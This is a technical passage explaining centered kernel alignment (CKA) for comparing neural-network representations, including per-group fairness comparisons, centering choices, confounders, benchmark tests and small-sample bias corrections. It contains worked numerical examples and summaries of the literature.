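Some measures avoid pairing. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) treated each subgroup's representations as a cloud of points and measured the distance between clouds in three ways, which gave correlated results. The farther apart the subgroups were, the more the model's performance depended on how much of the training data came from each. Two groups could be far apart by these measures and still have the same internal arrangement. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) instead used transposed CKA, a variant that puts units in the rows.

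### The representation and the group label

An analyst can also replace one of the models with the group label. The second table then has a single column, with +1 for each woman and −1 for each man, and each row still represents the same patient as in the first table.

Multiplying each activation by its label and summing gives the women's total minus the men's. With equal numbers of women and men, linear HSIC is therefore proportional to the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, and it is zero when the averages coincide. It would not detect a difference in spread, such as women's activations being widely scattered and men's tightly clustered around the same average.

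A Gaussian kernel can pick up such differences. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for the representation, together with a label kernel that equals 1 for two members of the same group and 0 otherwise. It finds the directions along which the groups' averages differ in the space the Gaussian kernel defines, then removes them. Other methods penalize dependence during training.

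A low score on this measure is often the goal, since it means that the representation carries little information about the group. But when outcomes differ between groups, complete independence makes some prediction errors unavoidable. In the intensive-care records that Yfantidou and colleagues used, 16.0 percent of patients aged 65 or over died, compared with 9.8 percent of younger patients. A model whose representation is independent of age group satisfies demographic parity, so its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 6.2 percentage points, the difference between their death rates.

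*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested the general form of this limit on five datasets, including census, credit and criminal justice records. It compared training representations to be independent of group across all examples with training them to be independent of group among examples that have the same outcome. The researchers then trained probes, classifiers that predict the group from the representation. After training for overall independence, probes limited to examples with the same outcome still identified the group well, sometimes better than in an ordinary model. A dependence score over all patients can therefore improve while the groups stay just as distinguishable among patients who died.

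### Centering on everyone or within the group

Conditioned CKA also depends on which average the analyst subtracts. The formula that Yfantidou and colleagues give has no centering step, although Hyrup and colleagues note that the linear form assumes centered tables. An analyst could subtract the average of all patients before selecting the women, or select the women and then subtract their average. The second option is the usual CKA on the women's rows, and it removes the women's average position from both models.

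Two examples, constructed to illustrate the arithmetic and not taken from trained networks, show how much this matters. Both use eight patients, four women with g = +1 and four men with g = −1. Within each group, the four patients' values follow two patterns, u = (1, 1, −1, −1) and v = (1, −1, 1, −1). These patterns are unrelated because their elementwise products, (1, −1, −1, 1), sum to zero.

In the first example, one model has the columns 5g and u, and the other has 5g and v. Both models separate women from men by a wide margin, but u and v are uncorrelated within each group. Over all eight patients, the shared column contributes 8 × 25 = 200 to XᵀY, and every other entry is zero. Each model's XᵀX has 200 and 8 on its diagonal, so pooled CKA is 200²/(200² + 8²), or about 0.998. Among the women alone, the column 5g is 5 in every row, so subtracting the women's average turns it into zeros.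 Only u and v remain, and conditioned CKA is 0, as it is for the men.

In the second example, one model has only the column u, and the other also has the column 5g, which separates the groups. Pooled CKA is 8²/(8 × √(8² + 200²)), or about 0.04. Within either group, centering again removes 5g and leaves u in both models, so conditioned CKA is 1.

| Columns in the two models | Pooled CKA | One group's rows, centered on all patients | One group's rows, centered on that group |
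|---|---|---|---|
| (5g, u) and (5g, v) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 |
| (u) and (u, 5g) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

The middle column of scores shows why the analyst needs to center the data within the group after selecting its rows. If the analyst centers on all patients instead, the group's average position stays in both tables as a constant and dominates the result, as in the uncentered alignment that Cortes and colleagues criticized. A study that reports conditioned CKA therefore needs to state how it centered the data.

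The pooled XᵀY is the sum of each group's own centered XᵀY plus a term for the distances between group averages. The groups' conditioned scores do not include that term, so pooled CKA is not an average of them. The term also affects the choice of baseline. Yfantidou and colleagues compared each group's scores with those for a random subset with equal numbers from every group. When each set of rows is centered separately, only the mixed subset retains the distances between groups. A group's score can therefore differ from the baseline even if the models treat its members no differently from anyone else.

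Centering within each group helps find disagreement about individual patients, which the distance between groups can hide, as in the first example. But it also removes any uniform shift of one group. Suppose the next layer of the second model in the second example adds the column 5g to its estimate of risk. Every woman's estimate rises by the same amount relative to every man's, and the model flags more women, but conditioned CKA with the other model is still 1 for both sexes. Linear CKA between the representation and the group label detects the shift. It is 0 for the model that has only u and 0.999 for the model that also has 5g.

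CKA ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale as well as shifts, and conditioned CKA ignores them separately for each group. Suppose one model has the column u, which might represent severity of illness, and another has u for women and −u for men. Conditioned CKA is again 1 in both groups, while pooled CKA is 0. A single threshold that selects the sickest patients of both sexes in the first model would select the sickest women and the healthiest men in the second. Conditioned CKA can therefore be high for every group even when no common decision rule works on one of the representations.

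### Groups differ in more than the attribute

Even with suitable centering, a gap between conditioned scores may come from something other than the protected attribute. Groups of patients often differ in age, diagnosis and outcome, and each difference changes which directions vary most in the representation. For example, Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so comparing Medicare and Medicaid patients partly means comparing older and younger people. In the intensive-care records, 14.9 percent of Medicare patients died, compared with 10.5 percent of Medicaid patients.

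A difference in death rates alone can produce a gap, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two models share one direction, which separates patients who died from those who survived, and each also has one direction unrelated to the other model. Let the squared distance between the dead and the survivors be 10 times the variance along an unrelated direction. If a share p of the group died, the variance along the shared direction is R = 10p(1 − p) times that along an unrelated one, and conditioned CKA in a large sample is R²/(R² + 1).

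CKA is 0.64 for patients aged 65 or over (p = 0.160, R = 1.34) and 0.44 for younger patients (p = 0.098, R = 0.88). Neither model distinguishes between older and younger patients with the same outcome, so the gap of 0.20 arises only because a larger proportion of the older patients died.

Matching removes this kind of gap. The analyst draws the same number of patients from each group, with the same mix of outcomes, ages and diagnoses, and recomputes the scores. If the gap disappears, the mix was probably responsible. For a stricter comparison, the analyst can compute CKA separately among patients who died and patients who survived, which Lu and colleagues list as an established variant called class-conditional CKA. Both approaches leave fewer patients in each calculation, and small samples inflate the score.

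Matching also changes what the comparison measures. If Medicaid patients arrive at the hospital sicker because they had worse care beforehand, matching on severity removes a difference that researchers studying fairness might want to keep. Matching is also limited to the information in the records.

### Removing similarity inherited from the inputs

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different confounder, the similarity of the inputs. Two patients with nearly identical records will probably be close together in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Both models' Gram matrices then share a pattern that comes from the data, and CKA counts it as agreement between the models. If this pattern is stronger in one group's records, perhaps because a few patients have extreme measurements, that group's conditioned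 score can be higher for that reason alone.

Their correction subtracts the shared pattern before comparing the models. The analyst builds a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and a matrix K from a layer's activations. A regression with one coefficient then predicts the entries of K from those of K₀:

α = Σ K₀(i,j) K(i,j) / Σ K₀(i,j)²

dK = K − αK₀

The remainder, dK, contains the similarities between examples that the inputs don't account for linearly. Subtracting one Gram matrix from another can produce negative eigenvalues, which the Gram matrix of a set of points can't have, so the method removes them and rescales the rest. The deconfounded score is the CKA between the two models' corrected matrices.

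Their first demonstration used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight, then ran 20 small images through the first layer of each.

| Pair of networks | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| The trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images | 0.95 | 0.72 |

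Ordinary CKA gave the random pair a higher similarity score than the related pair, and the correction reversed the order. In a larger test, the researchers checked whether each score could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 percent of the trained pairs, depending on how they made the random networks. Deconfounded CKA identified all the trained pairs. From the fifth block on, neither score identified more than 4 percent, so the correction mostly helps in early layers.

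Another experiment by Cui and colleagues is closer to a demographic comparison because it measured the same networks on different populations of inputs. They added increasing amounts of noise to a trained network and computed each noisy version's similarity to the original on 19 sets of images, each corrupted in a different way. A good measure should consistently rate the less noisy version as more similar. Ordinary CKA did so in 18 percent of cases and deconfounded CKA in 29 percent, compared with 65 and 80 percent when the inputs all came from one population. Even with the correction, comparing scores across populations remained unreliable.

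It only slightly strengthened the relationship between similarity and behavior. Among 50 networks trained from different random starts, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and the difference in accuracy on corrupted images rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) later adopted deconfounded CKA. Even after this correction, the representations in its models were almost identical in the initial layers and became less similar in later layers.

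To compare groups, the analyst would compute K₀ separately from each group's inputs. The regression may remove relevant similarity. If two models both faithfully preserve the differences between patients' records, they are alike in that respect, but the corrected score does not reflect this similarity. In the extreme case, if a layer passes its inputs through unchanged, K equals K₀, so dK is zero and the score is undefined.

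The correction also doesn't adjust for differences in outcomes between the groups. If both models separate deaths from survivors more sharply than the raw records do, part of that shared separation remains in dK, and the group with more deaths can still score higher. The regression could replace K₀ with a table of similarities in age and diagnosis, but Cui and colleagues tested only the similarity of the inputs and of the preceding layer.

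## Tests of CKA where the right answer is known

Researchers test CKA on cases where they already know the answer, because no one knows in advance how similar two hospitals' neural networks are and so no one can check their CKA score directly. They either train networks whose layers should correspond or alter a representation in a way whose effect they can measure.

### Matching layers across training runs

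Kornblith and colleagues included one such test when they proposed CKA for neural networks. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer in one should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. The researchers trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each similarity index matched layers at the same position, leaving out the output layer. Random guessing among the remaining nine layers would be right about 11 percent of the time.

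| Index | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation, weakest components dropped first | 15.1% |
| Canonical correlation, weighted by share of activity | 11.1% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |

Linear HSIC probably picked the wrong layer so often because, without CKA's normalization, it favors layers with large activations.

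CKA had no such lead on Transformers, the design behind most language models. The researchers trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and took the representation at four points in each layer. Depending on the point, linear CKA matched a layer to its counterpart in 73.6 to 95.6 percent of cases, and mean squared canonical correlation did so in 87.8 to 95.3 percent.

A match counts as correct if the twin scores higher than the other layers, whatever the scores are. The test therefore supports using CKA to rank layers, but it gives much less support for treating a score of 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women as a real difference in similarity.

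In a check closer to a demographic comparison, they computed CKA separately on the images of each CIFAR-10 class. The average of the ten results was similar to the scores on all images together. But an average can hide one class that behaves differently, and these networks had similar designs and were trained on the same data.

### Deleting part of a representation

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that an index should change little when networks differ only in their random initialization, and a lot when a representation loses information that a task needs. They mainly studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units.

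CKA had the first property. Under CKA, the seventh layers of two separately trained BERTs were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network. Under weighted canonical correlation, the two seventh layers were farther apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of the same network.

To test the second property, the researchers deleted the last layer's principal components, starting with the weakest, and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences from what remained. They called the damage detectable once an index gave a lower similarity between the damaged layer and the original than between two BERTs trained from different random starts. The probe was 80 percent accurate before any deletions, and guessing would give 50 percent.

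| Index | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

In a trained network, a representation could lose 17 points of accuracy on a task before its CKA with the original fell below the CKA between two ordinary training runs. This happens because CKA depends on squared variance.

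The researchers also measured how well each index's distances tracked differences in accuracy. When the representations came from different layers and random starts, CKA had the highest rank correlations of the three on language tasks, 0.88 and 0.91. When the differences came from deleted components, it had the lowest, 0.75, against 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for weighted canonical correlation. No index reached 0.25 on the hardest tests, which compared networks that differed only in their random starts and measured accuracy on unusual inputs.

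### Moving some of the examples

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* analyzes a different kind of change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a centered representation, copied it, and moved some of the examples in the copy by a distance c, all in the same direction. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √d

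Here ρ is the share of examples that stay in place, m is their average position, and E‖x‖² is the average squared distance of all examples from the center. The last term, d, is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It estimates how many directions the representation effectively varies along, and in trained networks it is usually far smaller than the number of units.

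The product of the formula's first two factors is the share of the original variance that lies between the two subsets' average positions. If that share is 2 percent and d is 10, CKA falls toward 0.02 × √10, or about 0.06, as the shift grows. Once the shift is large enough, the copy's Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which examples moved, so CKA approaches the linear CKA between the original representation and a column that labels each example as moved or unmoved.

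The proof holds even if the shift has no effect on what the network does. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, that layer's units receive the same weighted input as before. The shift can also leave two classes separable by the same boundary with the same margin.

Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube in a random direction. The distances within each cube stayed the same, yet CKA soon fell below 0.2. Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of half the median distance or more gave similar results. A bandwidth of 0.2 times the median left the score unchanged, but that bandwidth also did worse at matching layers.

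They repeated the test on the last hidden layer of an image network, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A linear classifier separated the classes with about 91 percent accuracy. They then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved versions fell to nearly 0, although the same classifier still sorted more than 90 percent of the images correctly in both. Moving a single image could also make CKA very low, but the image had to move much farther.

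### When the subset is a demographic group

The moved examples could be the women in a patient dataset. A low pooled score may then mean only that one model placed the women elsewhere, as in the earlier two-group example.

How much such a shift lowers pooled CKA depends on the size of the group. Suppose two models share ten uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and the second also moves one group by six standard deviations along an eleventh direction. If p is the group's share of the patients, the shift adds variance s = 36p(1 − p), and pooled CKA is √(10/(10 + s²)).

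| Group's share of patients | Pooled CKA |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.88 |

The same displacement largely determines the CKA score when it affects half the patients but barely lowers it when it affects a small minority. So a fairly high pooled score is weak evidence that two models place a minority in the same position.

Computing CKA within the group removes this shift but not the underlying problem. The group of women also has subsets, such as women on ventilators, and if one model moves the representations of such a subset, conditioned CKA for women falls. A reader who sees only the two conditioned scores could mistake this for a difference in how the models represent women generally.

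A single patient also affects the score more in a small group. In the same ten-direction example, one patient would have to move about 24 standard deviations to halve the score in a group of 100, compared with about 230 in a group of 10,000. Before interpreting a low score for a small group, an analyst can recompute it without the patients who have the largest activations.

### Dominant examples in ordinary networks

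Davari and colleagues moved the examples deliberately, but a similar imbalance arises in ordinary training. Researchers often display CKA as a square grid with the score for every pair of layers in a network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that in very wide or deep networks, these grids contain large blocks of consecutive layers that look almost identical. In those layers, the first principal component accounts for much of the variance, and removing it nearly erases the blocks.

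In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same researchers, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, traced that component to a small number of images. Most images lay close to zero along it, while some lay orders of magnitude farther out than the median. When the researchers left out the most extreme 10 percent of images, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1 percent was enough.

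These dominant images shared a simple feature that varied with the random start. They had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse. On Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue images used to detect cancer, dominant images shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

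In demographic comparisons, this creates a risk that the study did not test. If a background or staining pattern is more common in one group's images, those images will include more of the dominant examples. Two networks that happen to respond to different backgrounds could then get a low score for this group and a higher one for another, and retraining from a new random start could reverse the order. An analyst can guard against this by training each model from several random starts and checking whether the gap between groups persists.

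Nguyen and colleagues reduced the blocks by randomly altering the colors of training images, and eliminated them by penalizing any first component that held more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. An analyst who receives a finished model cannot use either method, because both change training. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead removes the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA in language models. This is easy, but it would not remove a strong direction spread over many units. And if one of the five units carries information about a group, the score no longer reflects that information.

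### Changing the map and keeping the accuracy

Davari and colleagues also asked how far CKA can change while a network keeps performing its task. They trained a network further to reproduce its original outputs while matching a CKA map of their choice. Whenever accuracy fell too far, the procedure gave more weight to reproducing the outputs.

The original network classified 85.9 percent of test images correctly, compared with 85.5 percent for a version with high CKA similarity between all layers and 85.4 percent for one with low similarity between all layers. When the target maps were drawings of a carrot, a goblin and a Christmas tree, the resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. Wide networks lost their block patterns when given a narrow network's map as the target, and their accuracy was between 93.2 and 94.1 percent.

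In the network with high similarity between all layers, a plot of the last hidden layer showed that part of a single class had moved away from the other images. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although the procedure was not explicitly set up to produce it.

These accuracies are averages over ten equally large classes, so an overall loss of half a percentage point could be a loss of five points in one class. The displaced class would be the first to check. The experiment shows that CKA maps can differ greatly even when average accuracy is nearly the same. A fairness study would also need the accuracy for each class or group.

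High CKA scores can also mislead. Another experiment compared a network trained on correct labels, one trained to memorize random labels, and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, but the filters looked completely different, and probes confirmed that the layers weren't equally useful.

### Benchmarks of many measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the later studies that tested CKA alongside its competitors. It compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets. No measure was best everywhere. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs (sets of linked items).

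The table gives CKA's results for one network of each type. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other rows measure how well CKA separates networks that were trained differently, where 1 is perfect separation.

| What CKA should reflect | Graph network | Language model (BERT) | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
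| Training on random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Amount of altered training data | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The shortcut test is the most relevant to fairness. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training data that always, sometimes or never revealed the label, much as a patient's sex might partly reveal a diagnosis. They then checked whether networks that relied on the feature to the same degree had the most similar representations. CKA scored perfectly for the graph and image networks but did poorly for BERT, where the best measures reached only 0.64. Even a measure that ranks first for language overall can fail to distinguish a language model that uses a shortcut from one that doesn't.

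Phonetics provides a different kind of known answer, because two resonances of the vocal tract largely determine how vowels sound relative to one another. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured these resonances directly from recordings in 15 languages. They then scored 27 representations of speech by how closely each reproduced the measured arrangement of the vowels, using CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of distances.

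The three measures ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 after the researchers excluded untrained networks and other controls. A raw CKA score can be misleading, because untrained networks already had a typical CKA of 0.67 with the correct arrangement, and pre-trained models scored only 0.029 higher than simple sound features.

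The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski drew random sets of English vowels and used RSA to recompute the advantage of pre-trained models over simple features for each set. With five vowels per set, this advantage differed by 0.146 on average between two draws, although it was only 0.0545 overall. The number of vowels had no measurable effect. The same problem would affect CKA, since an analyst chooses the examples before computing any measure.

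Their rankings of models mostly stayed the same when the method changed, except with very small sets of vowels. Their rankings of languages were not stable, and switching only the distance formula gave a second ranking that correlated at 0.43 with the first. Languages resemble demographic groups in that each one supplies its own examples. By analogy, asking which of several models is most similar to a reference model on women's records is safer than asking whether two models are more alike on women's records than on men's.

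### What the failures count against

Most of these failures concern what a score implies about a network's behavior. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for finding corresponding layers, and it remains good at that. In the ReSi example, CKA did best for BERT on the test based on distance between layers and worst on the test based on differences in accuracy. It also helped diagnose an image network that was too deep, with eight times the usual number of layers. More than half of the layers had high CKA similarity to the last one, and classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through.

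CKA's competitors also have trouble tracking network behavior, so replacing CKA with linear regression would not solve the problem. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks simple enough to analyze exactly and shows that a network's function can change while a hidden layer's representation stays the same, and vice versa. In its simulations, how well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on which type of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

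*Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter measures separated families of models better than more permissive ones. Measures that fit no mapping between the two representations also did better, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) classifies linear CKA as one of these. These results depend on models from the same family being more alike than models from different families, which *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges may not always be true.

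Davari and colleagues recommended using several measures, including Procrustes, and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures. They did not conclude that researchers should abandon CKA, and they noted that many applications may never encounter the shifts they studied. They urged particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as it often is for downloaded pre-trained models. A hospital that compares its own network with such a model can't retrain the downloaded model to see whether a gap between groups persists.

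## Why small groups get inflated scores

Standard CKA tends to give smaller groups higher scores, even when the two representations are unrelated. With only two patients, or two class averages, the score is exactly 1 whenever each model places the two at different points, so even two networks with random weights would get a perfect score. The effect weakens as the group grows, but it remains large until there are many more patients than units.

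### The score of two unrelated layers

Suppose two layers have p units each, and every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In an unlimited population, linear CKA between the layers would be 0. In a sample of n examples, the terms of the formula ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖) work out as follows:

- **Numerator.** XᵀY has p² entries. Each entry is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages about n. The squares add up to about p²n.
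- **Denominator.** XᵀX has p diagonal entries. Each is a sum of n squares and comes to about n, so together they contribute about pn² to ‖XᵀX‖². The remaining entries behave like those of XᵀY and contribute about p²n. The total is pn(n + p), and ‖YᵀY‖² has the same value, so the product of the two norms is also pn(n + p).

Dividing gives:

CKA ≈ p²n / (pn(n + p)) = p / (n + p)

If the layers have different widths, p and q, the result is √(p/(n + p) × q/(n + q)).

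| Examples in the group | 96 units | 1,536 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

When two unrelated models each have 96 units, the width of the last convolutional layer in the mortality network, their CKA score is about 0.66 on a group of 50 and about 0.09 on a group of 1,000. The patient groups that Yfantidou and colleagues compared differ greatly in size, so the models' representations of a minority group can look more similar just because the group has fewer patients.

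When units far outnumber examples, random activation vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the two Gram matrices become almost identical, as they do with a very narrow Gaussian kernel. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) identifies this as a problem for fingerprinting, which tests whether one language model derives from another. Unrelated models can get a high CKA score because the test often uses few prompts and very wide layers.

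Units in a trained layer are correlated, so the layer behaves as if it had fewer of them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for this case. If an analyst shuffles the rows of one model's table, so that each patient is matched with a random other, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is:

√(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two layers' participation ratios, or effective dimensions, in that sample. If both are 5, unrelated layers score about 0.10 for a group of 50 and 0.005 for a group of 1,000. The inflation in trained networks is therefore usually smaller than in the table. The formula also implies that if two groups are the same size, the one whose patients vary in more ways has a higher chance score.

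### When the models really are similar

The inflation doesn't disappear when two models have something in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyzed two layers whose activations mix a shared signal with separate noise. They proved that if the number of examples stays fixed while the layers widen, the score approaches 1 regardless of the true similarity. Let c be the CKA in an unlimited population. Repeating the derivation above for their setup gives:

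CKA ≈ (p + cn) / (n + p)

The expected score is a weighted average of the true CKA and 1, with more weight on 1 for smaller groups. With 96 units and a true CKA of 0.5 in both groups, the expected score is about 0.83 for 50 patients and 0.54 for 1,000.

This inflation can reverse the ranking of two groups. If the true CKA is 0.3 for a minority of 50 and 0.7 for a majority of 1,000, the measured scores are about 0.76 and 0.73. An analyst would conclude that the models agree slightly more about the minority, when they agree much less.

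### The debiased estimator

Ordinary HSIC compares every patient with every patient, including with themselves. A patient's similarity to themselves is large in any model, so these entries add to the apparent agreement whether or not the models are related. Debiased CKA leaves them out:

1. Build the two Gram matrices, K and L, and set every diagonal entry to zero.
2. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products. Call the sum S₁.
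3. Add up each patient's row in K and in L, multiply the two row totals, and add the results over all patients. Call this S₂.
4. Multiply the sum of all entries in K by the sum of all entries in L. Call this S₃.
5. Combine the three quantities:

HSICᵤ = [S₁ − 2S₂/(n − 2) + S₃/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

6. Use HSICᵤ for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula.

The S₂ and S₃ terms replace the usual centering, which would reintroduce the diagonal entries. The estimator needs at least four examples because it divides by n − 3. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that the result can range from −1 to 1, whereas ordinary CKA can't go below zero.

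The four patients from the earlier worked example show both the benefit and the limitation of debiasing. Ordinary CKA between the diamond and the square is 0.857, and debiased CKA is 1. If the diamond is compared with a copy in which the rows for patients 2 and 3 are swapped, ordinary CKA is 0.37 and debiased CKA is −0.5. Debiased CKA is 1 for 8 of the 24 possible orderings of the copy's rows and −0.5 for the other 16, so it averages exactly zero, while ordinary CKA averages 0.49. The debiased score is right on average, but a single score from four patients provides almost no information about how similar the representations are.

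According to Shi and colleagues' results, debiased CKA has a mean of zero and a variance of 2/(n(n − 3)) when an analyst shuffles the pairing of patients. The standard deviation of this noise is therefore 0.71 for 4 patients, 0.029 for 50 and 0.0014 for 1,000. Negative scores are a normal part of this variation and don't mean that two representations are opposites. Replacing them with zero before averaging brings back some of the upward bias.

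The name "debiased" is more accurate than "unbiased", because the ratio of these unbiased HSIC estimates still has a small bias.

### Brain recordings and shuffled images

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much this bias can distort a real comparison. They first compared a table of random numbers with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random tables with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Over this range, the formula for unequal widths predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. In their experiment, ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

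They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. The functional MRI data, which measure blood flow, came from three people viewing 720 images. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, came from 39 sensors over the back of the head in three people viewing 1,854 images. They computed CKA with the network and brain data matched by image, with the brain data in shuffled order, and with random numbers in place of the brain data.

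| Brain data | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | Zero |
| MRI, shuffled images | Almost as high as with matched images | Zero |
| MRI, matched images | Slightly higher than when shuffled | Small but positive in some regions |
| MEG, shuffled images | Same as with matched images | Zero |
| MEG, matched images | Same as when shuffled | About zero |

Ordinary CKA between both networks and the MEG recordings did not change when each image was paired with the brain's response to a different image. A researcher who computed only this score could have reported a resemblance without evidence for it. Debiased CKA also recovered a known pattern in the MRI data, in which early visual regions resemble early network layers and later regions resemble later layers.

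The size of a brain region affects ordinary CKA too. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, compared with 112 for a face-selective region in the left hemisphere. By the formula for unequal widths, random data of these two sizes would get scores that differ by a factor of about two when compared with the same network layer. Region size sets the number of columns in the data, so it changes the same column-to-row ratio that group size changes through the number of rows.

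Murphy and colleagues suggested that ordinary CKA also responds to a general pattern in brain activity that doesn't depend on the image. Shi and colleagues' formula explains the average shuffled score more simply, without such a pattern, because the score depends only on the number of images and the effective dimensions of the two tables.

The shuffled control has since become a routine check. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied it to layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units using 25,000 samples, and debiased CKA was at most 0.00054.

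### When the units are also a sample

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of examples but not for a limited number of units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) showed that debiased CKA is too low when researchers record only some of a brain's neurons. If two populations have the same effective dimension γ and researchers record Q neurons from each, the expected score is roughly the true CKA divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. For two perfectly aligned populations, each with an effective dimension of 300 and 200 recorded neurons, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1.

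This result qualifies Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that debiased CKA no longer depended on the number of units. They based that conclusion on random tables, for which debiased CKA gave zero at any width. Chun and colleagues point out that the conclusion holds only when the real similarity is zero. Their estimator also leaves out products in which the same neuron appears twice. On recordings from two monkeys, it gave a similarity between the animals of about 0.6 for an early visual area, 0.45 for an intermediate one and 0.3 for a late one, and these values changed little with the number of electrodes.

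An analyst who compares two finished networks normally has every unit and does not need this correction. It matters if the analyst keeps only a random subset of units to save computation, because the score then falls more for groups with a higher effective dimension. With 96 sampled units, it falls by about 9 percent for a group with an effective dimension of 10 and by about 34 percent for one with 50.

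Xiong and colleagues studied the sampling of examples and units together, using the distance between the two centered Gram matrices instead of CKA. Dropping CKA's normalization let them build an unbiased estimator of the squared distance and bound its error. The estimator's variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/n + 1/p + 1/q, where n is the number of examples and p and q are the numbers of sampled units. Adding units can't make up for having few patients, because the 1/n term remains. However, the distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, so it can be larger for one group because that group's activations are more spread out.

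### Calibrating a score against chance

Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any similarity measure. The analyst shuffles the rows of one model's table many times (they used 200 shuffles) and computes the score each time. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is then:

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

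A perfect match still scores 1 after calibration. In the approximation for models that share a signal, subtracting the average chance score and rescaling this way would recover the true value exactly. The calibrated score is slightly lower than the true value because it uses τ, which is higher than the average chance score. In simulations with 128 to 4,096 examples, the method classified unrelated representations as similar at most 5 percent of the time.

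The researchers used calibration to test the claim that larger vision and language models are converging on the same representation of the world. On 1,024 pairs of images and captions, ordinary CKA between the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. After calibration, this correlation fell to 0.45. A measure of whether the models share the same nearest neighbors kept a correlation of about 0.85.

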